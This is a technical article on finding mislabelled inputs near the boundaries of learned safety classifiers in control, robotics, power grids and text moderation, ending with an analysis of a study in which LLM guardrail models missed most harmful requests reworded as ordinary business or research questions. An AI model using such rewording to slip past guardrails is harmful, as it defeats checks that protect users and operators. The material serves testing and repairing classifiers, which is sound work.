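# Finding adversarial inputs near the decision boundaries of learned safety classifiers

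## What a learned safety classifier is and how it errs

A learned safety classifier is a trained model, often a neural network, that labels an input safe or unsafe. The input may be the state of a machine, a robot's next action, the operating point of a power grid or a piece of text. Engineers use such a model when a more reliable check is too slow or too expensive to run on every input. A good classifier labels nearly all inputs correctly. Its remaining mistakes are often close to the border between safe and unsafe, where a small change can turn a correctly labeled input into a mislabeled one. An adversarial input is a mislabeled input that someone finds by deliberate search. Testers look for these inputs so that developers can repair the classifier before people rely on it.

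### What the classifier replaces

In control engineering, the classifier labels a system's current state by whether the system could reach a dangerous state from there within a set time. Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, trained networks to do this for six benchmark systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches of mode. For most systems of this kind, no algorithm can compute the correct label in every case, so even specialised tools approximate. The networks took about a millisecond to classify a state, which is fast enough to monitor a system as it runs.

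In power grids the input is an operating point, meaning how much each generator produces and each consumer draws, and the point is safe if the grid stays within its limits after equipment fails. Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* that the number of ways k of a grid's m lines can fail together grows roughly as m to the power k. Operators therefore check single failures plus a short list of worse ones that they pick by rule of thumb. Christianson and colleagues' network sped up the screening 10 to 20 times on a standard test grid. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) timed a full calculation on a small grid at 0.22 seconds per operating point and their network at 0.00007 seconds.

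In robotics, the classifier often predicts whether a robot in a given pose would touch an obstacle. The exact test compares the shapes of the robot and obstacles piece by piece, and motion planners run it so often that it is usually the bottleneck, according to Tubul, Tamar and colleagues (2025) in *From Configuration-Space Clearance to Feature-Space Margin*. Das and Yip (2019), in *Learning-Based Proxy Collision Detection for Robot Motion Planning Applications*, replaced the exact test with a learned model and achieved speedups of up to ten times. Other robots use a classifier to filter actions. It scores each action the planner proposes, and a backup controller takes over when the score is bad.

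In text moderation, the input is a message or a chatbot's reply, and the classifier stands in for people who would otherwise check every item against a written policy.

### Score, threshold and the two boundaries

The classifier computes a score for the input and compares it with a fixed threshold. Sign conventions differ between papers. In the robot classifier of *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a negative score means unsafe, and training pushes the scores of safe observations above a small positive constant and those of unsafe observations below its negative. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares filters that use the opposite convention and refuse an action when its score is high. The power-grid networks of Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis have one output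 for each of the two labels and choose the label with the larger output, with ties going to "unsafe". This is equivalent to using the difference between the outputs as the score and zero as the threshold. For a score s(x) that rises with safety and a threshold τ, the classifier labels x "safe" when s(x) > τ and "unsafe" otherwise.

An input's true label is the one it ought to get, and the label source is whatever supplies that label during testing. Phan and colleagues used a solver that proves statements about the system's future, or a simulator where the present state fully determines the future. For collision checking, *DiffCo* (2021) describes the common practice of labelling a batch of random poses with a geometric checker and training the faster model on them. Where the truth is a matter of human judgement, people are the label source. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and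 Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits and accepted that an image's true label had changed only when 70% of their human judges agreed on the new one. A label source can also fail to decide. Phan and colleagues planned to count a state as unsafe if their solver returned no answer, though it always returned one.

The true boundary is the surface that separates inputs that are actually safe from those that are unsafe. The learned boundary is the surface where the classifier's score equals the threshold and its label changes. Moving the threshold moves the learned boundary but not the true one. The classifier mislabels inputs that lie between the two boundaries.

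A wrong label is either false safe, when the classifier labels an unsafe input "safe", or false unsafe, when it labels a safe input "unsafe". (Much of the literature calls a false safe label a "false negative", because "positive" there means unsafe.) The two errors rarely do equal harm. On a power grid, as Christianson and colleagues note, a false unsafe label may only make the operator more cautious, while a false safe label can lead to cascading failures. But a robot whose filter refuses too many safe actions does not get its work done.

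Published error rates can't always be compared directly, because researchers divide by different totals. Mootz and colleagues use the false safe rate, which is the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier labels safe. Phan and colleagues instead divide by all test samples to get their "false-negative rate", which was between 0 and 0.0033 before tuning. On the hardest grid that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tried, the network labelled 609 unsafe operating points safe, which is 4.4% of the 13,944 unsafe points but 3.3% of all 18,204 test points. It also labelled 1,112 of the 4,260 safe points unsafe, about 26%, and its overall accuracy was 90.5%.

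### A braking example

We can work out every error by hand in a small example. A car drives at speed v, between 0 and 30 m/s, towards an obstacle at distance d, between 0 and 100 m. Its brakes slow it at a constant rate a = 5 m/s², so it travels v²/(2a) = v²/10 metres before it stops. The state (v, d) is unsafe when d is at most v²/10, and safe otherwise. The true boundary is the curve d = v²/10, which rises from 0 m at standstill to 90 m at full speed.

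Suppose that a trained classifier has a learned boundary made of three straight pieces, as a small neural network might produce:

L(v) = the largest of v − 2.5, 3v − 22.5 and 5v − 62.5.

Its score is d − L(v), its threshold is 0, and so it labels a state safe when d is greater than L(v).

Each straight piece touches the true curve at one speed and runs below it everywhere else. For the piece v − 2.5, the distance up to the curve is v²/10 − v + 2.5, which equals (v − 5)²/10. For the other two pieces, it is (v − 15)²/10 and (v − 25)²/10. A square is never negative, so the learned boundary never rises above the true one, and the only errors are unsafe states labeled safe. These lie in the thin strip between the line and the curve. The strip is thickest at 10, 20 and 30 m/s, where the nearest touching point is 5 m/s away and the gap is 5²/10 = 2.5 m.

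If the states are spread evenly over the whole range, we can calculate the error rates from areas. The full range covers 30 × 100 = 3,000 units, and the unsafe states, under the curve, cover 30³/30 = 900, or 30%. The gap over the three stretches of 10 m/s adds up to 25 units. This includes a triangle of 3.125 units at negative distances, where there are no states, because the learned boundary falls below zero at speeds under 2.5 m/s. Subtracting the triangle leaves a strip of 21.875 units of false safe states.

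| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| False safe states, as a share of all states | 21.875 / 3,000 = 0.73% |
| False safe rate (share of unsafe states) | 21.875 / 900 = 2.4% |
| False unsafe states | none |
| Accuracy | 99.27% |
| Largest gap between the boundaries | 2.5 m |

The classifier is 99.27% accurate and its errors are small in metres, but in the worst state it wrongly labels safe, a car that brakes immediately still hits the obstacle at almost 5 m/s. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2.5 m would remove every false safe label, but it would also label about 2.4% of the safe states unsafe.

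### Two errors next to a correct label

A slight change to an input that the classifier labels correctly can produce two kinds of error. In a wrong flip, the classifier's label changes although the true label stays the same. In a missed change, the true label changes but the classifier's does not. If both labels change or neither does, the classifier is still correct.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, traced these errors to two opposite defects. A network can be too sensitive, responding to changes that are irrelevant to its task, and it can be too invariant, failing to respond to changes that matter. They found both defects in the same image classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues later formalized the distinction in a way that also applies to safety classifiers. Let f be the classifier's label and c the true label, and let x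 be an input with f(x) = c(x). To find wrong flips, one searches within some distance ε of x for an x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), assuming that so small a change doesn't alter the true label. A missed change is an x′ within ε of x with f(x′) = f(x) but c(x′) ≠ c(x).

With only two labels, the starting sample's true label determines which error each kind of failure produces. Suppose x is safe and correctly labelled, and x′ is a missed change. The classifier's label stays the same, so f(x′) is "safe", but the true label has changed, so c(x′) is "unsafe". Every missed change from a safe sample is therefore a false safe label, while a wrong flip from a safe sample is a false unsafe label. For unsafe starting samples the results are reversed, so the wrong flips are the false safe labels.

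In the braking example, at a speed of 10 m/s, the true boundary is at 10 m and the learned boundary is at 7.5 m.

| Change in distance | Classifier's label | True label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 m to 9.5 m | safe, stays safe | safe, becomes unsafe | missed change: false safe label |
| 7 m to 8 m | unsafe, becomes safe | unsafe, stays unsafe | wrong flip: false safe label |
| 10.5 m to 7 m | safe, becomes unsafe | safe, becomes unsafe | correct flip: no error |

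The last row matters when planning a search. A tester who starts from safe states in this example and records only label flips will find no errors, however long the search runs, because every flip from that side lands on a state that really is unsafe. The false safe states lie between 10 m and 7.5 m, before the label flips.

The same errors occur with many more than two variables. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) built a classifier to distinguish points on two concentric spheres of slightly different sizes in 500 dimensions. The classifier ignored ten of the dimensions and still scored nearly 100% on test data. Searches from the outer sphere found wrong flips but no missed changes, while searches from the inner sphere found missed changes but no wrong flips. They also describe a classifier that returns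 the same label for every input. Its label never flips, so a test that counts flips would rate it perfectly robust. If that label is "safe", its false safe rate is 100%.

### Why a label flip alone proves no error

Even a perfect classifier must change its label somewhere, since safe and unsafe inputs both exist. For the car, a perfect classifier's learned boundary would lie exactly on the curve v²/10. At 10 m/s, moving from 10.5 m to 9.5 m would correctly flip its label.

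Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the definition, and the literature has used at least three. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted them by what the new label f(x′) has to differ from:

- the classifier's earlier label f(x), which they call prediction change;
- the true label of the original input, c(x), called corrupted instance;
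- the true label of the changed input, c(x′), called error region.

When the input moves to 9.5 m, the perfect classifier correctly changes its label to "unsafe". The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count this as a failure, because the new label differs from the old label and from the old truth. The error-region definition does not. The flawed classifier wrongly keeps the label "safe" after the same move, and only the error-region definition counts that as a failure. The error-region definition is therefore the right one for safety testing.

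The drawback of the error-region definition is that it needs a true label for every changed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes the error region as typically impossible to measure for this reason, and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. The drawback is serious for a text filter, because a person would have to read each new text. It matters less in control, robotics and power grids, where a simulator or solver can label new inputs on request, though slowly.

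A flip proves an error when the change is too small to alter the true label. Tubul and colleagues define the clearance of a robot's pose as its distance to the nearest pose with the opposite true label. If the starting label was correct, any flip within that distance is wrong. In the car example at 10 m/s, a state at 7 m is 3 m from the nearest safe state, so the flip at 8 m needs no further check. Beyond the clearance, or where the clearance is unknown, the flip has to be checked against the label source.

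Whenever a change to an operating point flipped a network's label, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis computed the changed point's true label before calling the change adversarial. On one small grid, a change of 0.5% of each generator's range turned a correct "safe" into a false "unsafe". On another grid, after they retrained the network, many of the flips under changes larger than 1% were correct because the change had moved the operating point across the true boundary.

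## Why the learned boundary departs from the true one

The classifier in the braking example makes mistakes because its boundary consists of three straight pieces, which cannot follow the curve of the true boundary. Other classifiers make mistakes for other reasons, and more training data helps with only some of them. A tester who finds a false safe state should therefore look for its cause before anyone retrains the model.

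### Too few samples, or too simple a model

A training sample can correct the learned boundary only if it lies where the boundary is wrong. In the braking example, the false safe strip covers 0.73% of all states. If developers train on 100 states drawn uniformly at random from the range, there is a 48% chance that none of them falls in the strip (0.9927 to the power 100), and then nothing in the data contradicts the wrong boundary. Of 1,000 states, about seven would fall in the strip, and a flexible enough model could use them to correct the boundary.

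A rigid model cannot match a curved boundary exactly, even with more data. With n straight pieces of equal width, each touching the curve at its middle, the largest gap is 22.5/n² metres. That is 2.5 m for three pieces, about 0.6 m for six and 2.5 cm for thirty. More data might push the three pieces up by 1.25 m, which would halve the largest gap, but the model would then label some safe states unsafe, which it did not do before.

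The tester can find out whether the model is too simple or had too few samples by running the classifier on its own training samples near the boundary. A model that is too simple gets many of them wrong and needs more capacity. A model that had too few samples gets them right but fails on new states in between, so it needs more samples near the boundary.

### A loss that averages

Training lowers the average loss over all samples, and a thin strip of misclassified samples near the boundary adds little to that average. A common loss for one sample is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is how far the score lies on the correct side of the threshold. Moving m from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the classifier's label from right to wrong but raises the loss only from 0.644 to 0.744. If this happens to 0.73% of the samples, the average rises by about 0.0007. Training can easily offset that by making the scores of correctly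 labelled samples far from the threshold a little more extreme.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, analysed a flat boundary on data with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. When they tilted the boundary towards the second direction, from 10% to 90% of a right angle, only 0.2% of the labels changed, but one sample's distance from the boundary fell from 0.99 standard deviations to 0.16. Test accuracy is almost the same after the tilt, but a change about six times smaller is enough to flip that sample's label.

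The sign of this cause is that the errors go away when developers retrain the same model with more weight on samples near the boundary. Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, prevented the worst tilting in linear classifiers. Adding random noise to the training inputs is a weaker remedy. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that even large noise added to small photographs barely reduced the networks' susceptibility and considerably lowered their accuracy. The noise helps little because a random change in high dimensions rarely points towards the boundary.

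### Wrong and disputed labels

The learned boundary can also be wrong because the training labels are wrong, even if the classifier reproduces them perfectly. Suppose the simulator in the braking example uses a deceleration of 5.5 m/s², but the real car decelerates at only 5 m/s². The simulator then puts the boundary at v²/11. A classifier that matches it exactly labels 9.1% of the unsafe states as safe, and at 30 m/s its boundary is 8.2 m too close to the obstacle. A test set from the same simulator would show no errors. To find the errors, the tester needs a second source of labels, such as braking trials with the real car.

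With text, people also disagree about the correct label. Suppose 60% of careful readers would call a message unsafe under the written policy. A majority vote of three such readers would label it "safe" 35% of the time, and a vote of nine would still do so 27% of the time. Similar messages therefore enter the training set with opposite labels, and the learned boundary among them depends partly on who happened to vote. The tester can detect this by sending the disputed messages to a new group of judges. If the new votes also split, more votes won't settle the label, and the policy needs a clearer rule.

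### Features that accompany harm

Some features are common in unsafe training samples but don't make a sample unsafe. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, and 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones contain an insult. A filter that only checks for insults is 92.5% accurate on this data, but it labels every threat that doesn't contain an insult as safe.

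A tester can expose such a filter by changing the feature and the meaning separately. Removing the insult from a threat causes a wrong flip, where the label changes to "safe" although the message is still a threat. Rewriting a polite message as a polite threat causes a missed change, where the label stays "safe". Developers can break the learned link between insults and threats by adding such pairs to the training data. Deleting known insults from the inputs is likely to fail, because the model can use other words that tend to appear with them.

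### A shift between training and use

The inputs a classifier receives in use may differ from those it was trained on, sometimes only in how often each occurs. The false safe rate of 2.4% in the braking example assumes that states are spread evenly. If drivers instead travel at 10 to 30 m/s and stay within 5 m of the true boundary on either side, the same classifier has a false safe rate of 16.7%, because far more of the unsafe states it receives lie in the strip. The tester can detect this kind of shift by comparing recorded inputs with the training set, and can correct it with new samples from actual use.

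In other cases the true boundary moves. If a wet road reduces the car's braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², its stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 40 m to 50 m. The recorded speeds and distances may look just like the training data, so the tester has to compare labels from both conditions to detect the change. Retraining on wet-road data works if the classifier will only be used on wet roads. If it has to handle both conditions, it also needs the road condition as an input.

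### Missing information

If a classifier receives only a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, retraining cannot correct errors that depend on whether the road is wet. At 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, the car can stop on a dry road but not on a wet one. The classifier gets the same two numbers in both cases and must give the same label, so it is wrong in one of them.

The problem is harder to spot in robots that work from camera images. A neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers called a representation. A second model predicts how each action will change the representation, which the safety classifier also uses as its input. If the encoder gives a safe state and an unsafe state the same representation, no classifier that uses this input can tell them apart.

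In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy built two cooking tasks to produce such failures on a real robot arm. In the first, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72 °C. The arm carried a colour camera and an infrared camera. The researchers recorded 180 lifts of the pan and took the true labels from the infrared images. Overheated wax has often visibly melted, so a colour image gives only a hint of the temperature. They trained one safety filter on colour images alone and another on images from both cameras. Over 20 trials, the two-camera filter always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85%.

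In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as unsafe. A colour image doesn't show whether the bottle is full until rice spills. The training data came from 650 recorded motions, half of them with an empty bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger did so for one sequence.

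Plain accuracy hid much of the problem. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each representation and estimated what share of the uncertainty about the safety label that representation removed. For the wax, colour images removed 22% and infrared images removed 80%. The colour-only classifier was still 87% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe samples, was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The wax figures come from about four recorded motions held back for evaluation, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between the cameras is large.

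The colour-only model's errors were also of an unexpected kind. When each wax model predicted 16 steps ahead, 1.8% of the colour-only model's predictions were false safe and 14.9% were false unsafe, compared with 2.0% and 0.4% for the two-camera model. In one recorded lift, the colour-only model predicted overheating even as the arm raised the pan off the heat. This may explain why the filter left the pan where it was, since a prediction that lifting would also fail gives the filter no basis for choosing it. False unsafe labels can therefore also cause harm when the mislabelled action is the one that would have prevented it.

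One fix used the infrared camera only during training, when a model learned to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images from the colour image alone. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. Its representation removed 15% of the uncertainty about current safety, no more than before. The extra training had taught the model that lifting the pan helps, but could not teach it to tell how hot the wax was. For the rice, a stricter threshold limited the spills, but the colour-only filter then also blocked 82% of the pours from an empty bottle.

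### When a lossy encoder still allows a guarantee

Those experiments show that discarding information can do harm, but some of what an encoder discards is harmless to lose. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) works out which losses of information rule out any guarantee.

Let x be the physical state, E(x) its representation and h(x) a measure of true safety, with x safe when h(x) ≥ 0. The goal is a function φ of the representation that is guaranteed never to overstate safety, so φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every state the system can reach. All reachable states that share a representation get the same value of φ, so that value can be no higher than the true safety of the least safe of them.

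In one counterexample, the state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, safety is measured by h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂ for some positive ℓ, and any nonzero x₂ grows exponentially. Suppose x₁ stays at 0. If x₂ starts at 0, it remains there and h is always 1. If x₂ starts slightly above 0, it grows and h falls without limit. Both runs produce the same representations and control inputs at every moment, so a monitor that reads only those cannot distinguish the runs, even from their whole history. The model that predicts the representation has zero error in both runs, so its error cannot be used to detect the danger either.

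This impossibility holds only when the discarded quantity does not affect the representation, the quantity grows, and safety falls without limit as it grows. If x₂ did affect x₁, a monitor could infer x₂ from how x₁ moves, although a weak effect would make the estimate sensitive to noise. If the loss of safety levelled off, a cautious φ would exist.

Mootz and colleagues' main condition is a form of what control engineers call detectability. Any discarded quantity that safety depends on must either show up in the representation over time or decay on its own. For linear systems, they proved under some technical assumptions that every properly calibrated φ gives a finite bound on true safety if the condition holds, and that no continuous φ gives any bound if it fails. The main assumptions are that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden motion lies exactly between growth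 and decay.

The bound they prove, which also covers nonlinear systems, is

h(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

Here γ is the largest error of the model that predicts the representation, L is the steepness of φ, and α sets how fast the filter lets φ fall. D is the largest drop in true safety from a chosen reference state to any other reachable state with the same representation. Earlier analyses gave the first term and left D implicit. Because the bound is below zero, the filter guarantees safety only if engineers build the margin into it.

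Mootz and colleagues estimated both terms for a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay on its track. They trained 30 ordinary encoders and 30 with an extra loss term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the representation. The second group's model error γ was no lower, but its median estimate of D was 0.032, compared with 0.803 for the ordinary encoders. The estimated margin was small enough to leave a usable guarantee for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the extra term, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders in the comparison. In trials, 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so good behaviour did not show which encoders could support a guarantee. The encoders took the physical state as input, which is much easier than working from images, and the estimates come from samples, so they are not proof of anything about states outside those samples.

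A tester can check for missing information by searching for pairs of states with nearly the same representation but opposite true labels. If such pairs are common, the remedy is a new sensor or a different encoder, because changing the classifier alone cannot separate them.

### Rival explanations of adversarial examples

Researchers in computer vision have long asked why a network that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel a copy with changes too small to see. These errors are wrong flips, since the true label stays the same. The explanations below don't cover missed changes. Most of the evidence comes from image networks from before 2025. Those results are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the explanations are still disputed.

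Tanay and Griffin's general explanation is boundary tilting. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can cut the sheet in the right place but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet elsewhere. On this account, adversarial changes should follow directions in which the training data hardly vary, and regularisation should weaken them. Tanay and Griffin also argue that a large number of dimensions is not enough to cause the problem. When they enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the changes that fooled a linear classifier remained just as visible. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea to neural networks, conjecturing that adversarial training (training on adversarial inputs) removes the tilt.

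*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes instead that training first pulls the boundary close to the sheet of images, then presses shallow dimples into it so that each training image ends up on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is then a tiny step off the sheet, which would explain why adversarial changes are small and look like noise. The paper's best evidence is that attacks that had to stay on the sheet needed changes 3.6 to 6.2 times as large as unrestricted attacks did, while attacks that had to leave it needed changes only 1% to 3% larger. Its measurement of direction is less convincing. The adversarial changes pointed mostly off the sheet, but random changes did so even more on two of the three image sets. The experiments also relied on another network's approximation of the sheet.

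The third account concerns the data more than the boundary's shape. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change. A network uses these patterns because they help it predict the label, and an attacker can alter them without a person noticing. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network did well on ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62% accuracy from repeating the experiment with randomly chosen wrong labels, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

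Both fragile features and dimples can explain that result. In Shamir and colleagues' geometric explanation, the altered images form a shifted sheet, and a boundary fitted to that sheet and its wrong labels ends up almost where the original was. The accounts differ more clearly on whether an adversarial input should also fool other networks. Fragile features belong to the data, so separately trained networks should pick up the same ones and make the same mistakes. Shamir and colleagues left these shared mistakes as an open problem.

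Crawford and colleagues used this difference to sort adversarial inputs. They attacked one network and checked whether the input also changed the outputs of four copies trained from different random starts. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of the successful inputs changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes. When it could change them by up to 8 steps, only 0.2% did. Many of the errors caused by the smaller changes were therefore peculiar to one network, and Crawford and colleagues call these bugs. The larger changes worked mostly through patterns that all the networks had learned.

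Bugs and fragile features also respond differently to tests and training methods. Small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes restored the correct label for 86% of inputs deliberately made to fool the original model but not the copies, against under 5% for ordinary attacks. A training method that seeks out flat regions of the loss cut the share of bugs at 3 steps from 40% to 16%, but attackers could still exploit the fragile features with changes no larger than before. Adversarial training raised the required size of those changes about fourfold.

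Filtering the data worked less well. Networks trained on images rebuilt to contain only robust features kept 2% accuracy under attack at 8 steps, against 62% for adversarially trained ones. Crawford and colleagues found that these networks had still learned fragile features from the supposedly clean images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests this may be because many fragile features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether fragile features are useful in their own right.

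A newer explanation is that adversarial vulnerability comes from overlapping features inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the finding that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and a small change to one can disturb others. In toy models, changing either the overlap or the robustness changed the other. In a full-size image network, they showed only that adversarial training reduces the overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that overlap is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this explanation with the older one: adversarial training removes fragile features, so the network has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

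No single explanation has been established, and several may be true together. Which ones matter most also depends on the input. If a classifier takes a few physical variables that all vary widely in training, its boundary has little room to tilt or form dimples, so the causes described earlier are more likely. For images and text, training a few copies of the classifier and checking whether they make the same mistake can help narrow down the cause. An error that only one copy makes suggests an accident of training, while an error that all of them make suggests a cause in the data, the labels or the inputs.

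| Cause | Sign | Cure that can work | Cure that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few samples near the boundary | Right on training samples, wrong on new ones between them | New samples near the boundary | More samples far from it |
| Model too simple | Wrong on its own training samples near the boundary | A more flexible model | More data |
| Loss that averages | Errors go away when samples near the boundary get more weight | Reweighting, regularisation, adversarial training | Random noise in training |
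| Wrong labels | Errors appear only with a second label source | Correcting the label source | A larger test set from the same source |
| Disputed labels | New judges split as well | A clearer policy | More votes under the old policy |
| Features that accompany harm | The label follows the feature when the meaning stays fixed | Training pairs that break the link | Deleting one known feature |
| Shift between training and use | Inputs in use, or their true labels, differ from the training data | Samples from actual use, plus an input for the changed condition | More samples from the old conditions |
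| Missing information | Safe and unsafe states share a representation | A new sensor or a different encoder | Any change to the classifier alone |

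## What a low test error does and does not show

Developers usually judge a classifier by its errors on a test set, a sample of labelled inputs that they keep out of training. The error rate on this sample estimates how often the classifier will be wrong on new inputs from the same source. It does not show which kinds of input the classifier gets wrong, or how close those inputs are to ones it labels correctly.

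### Why only unsafe inputs belong in the denominator

A classifier's accuracy depends on what share of the test inputs are unsafe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models, which are text classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot. One of them, a community version of Meta's LlamaGuard-7B, passed 99.4% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% of the harmful ones. About 65% of the prompts were harmful, so its accuracy was 38%. If only 1% had been harmful, the same model would have been 98.5% accurate while still catching only 4.5% of the harmful prompts.

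When unsafe inputs are rare, false safe labels can be a misleadingly small share of all inputs. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a classifier could miss most of them and still make this error on less than 1% of all prompts. A test report should therefore give the number of unsafe inputs and how many of them the classifier labelled safe. It should also give the share of safe inputs labelled unsafe at the same threshold, because any classifier can avoid false safe labels by labelling every input unsafe.

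### How many errors a clean test leaves room for

Suppose a tester draws n unsafe inputs independently and the classifier labels k of them safe. If the true false safe rate is p, the binomial distribution gives the chance of seeing k errors or fewer:

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance equals 5%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would turn out this well. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, limit. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, and its lower end is the p at which the chance of k errors or more equals 2.5%. For the 609 false safe labels among 13,944 unsafe points that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis reported, the interval runs from about 4.0% to 4.7%.

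When a test finds no errors, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and the approximation is called the rule of three. For n = 1,000, the exact limit is 0.299%. If the system then meets a million unsafe inputs, it could label almost 3,000 of them safe without contradicting the error-free test at this level of confidence. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but 1,000 samples can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million unsafe samples without an error, although better sampling designs can reduce that number. A single error in 1,000 samples raises the limit to 0.47%, and ten errors raise it to 1.7%.

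We can check the rule on the braking example, where the true false safe rate is 2.4%. A test on 100 random unsafe states finds no errors 8.5% of the time. The upper limit after such a test is 2.95%, which is above the true rate, as it should be.

The number n must count only unsafe inputs. If a filter catches all ten harmful messages in a test set of 10,000, the upper limit on its false safe rate is 26%, not 0.03%. The samples must also be independent. A thousand camera frames from ten drives, or a thousand rewordings of ten prompts, may carry little more information than ten samples.

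The limit also applies only to inputs from the same source as the test set, in the same proportions, as the jump to 16.7% in the braking example showed. It does not hold if developers use the test set to choose the threshold or the model, since they will tend to pick whichever happened to do best on that set. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a text guardrail whose developers left one test set untouched until the model was final. That set has 156 requests, all of them attacks, so even a perfect score would leave an upper limit of 1.9%.

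### How an average hides a weak group

Young's test, published as a preprint in November 2025, used 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Most of the new prompts were requests that Young considered harmful, worded as ordinary questions about business, research or customer service. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3% (95% interval 83.4% to 87.1%). It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

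The new prompts made up only a tenth of the test, so they had little effect on overall accuracy. If Qwen3Guard-8B had got every new prompt wrong, its overall accuracy would still have been 81.9%. The interval doesn't reveal poor performance on new prompts either, because it measures only the random variation between samples of 1,445 prompts drawn from the same mix.

| Model | All prompts | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts passed |
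|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so the many harmless prompts in the public set do not explain the drop.

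Loss of accuracy on new prompts is a poor measure of a guardrail by itself, though Young proposes it as the main one. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost the least, 6.5 points, but it was right only about half the time on both the old and the new prompts, and random guessing would lose nothing. Accuracy on the new prompts alone is no better, because 135 of the 145 were labelled harmful and a filter that refused everything would score 93%.

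There are several reasons to doubt the exact size of the drop:

- With only 145 new prompts, the 95% interval for Qwen3Guard-8B's score on them runs from about 26% to 42%. This is still far below 91%.
- Young, the preprint's only author, acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Each model saw each prompt once, in English and with no earlier conversation.
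- Some of the labels are open to dispute. The prompts that Young expected models to refuse include a customer's plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death and, apparently, a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. The annotators agreed closely with each other, but a guardrail built for a different policy could be right to pass such requests.
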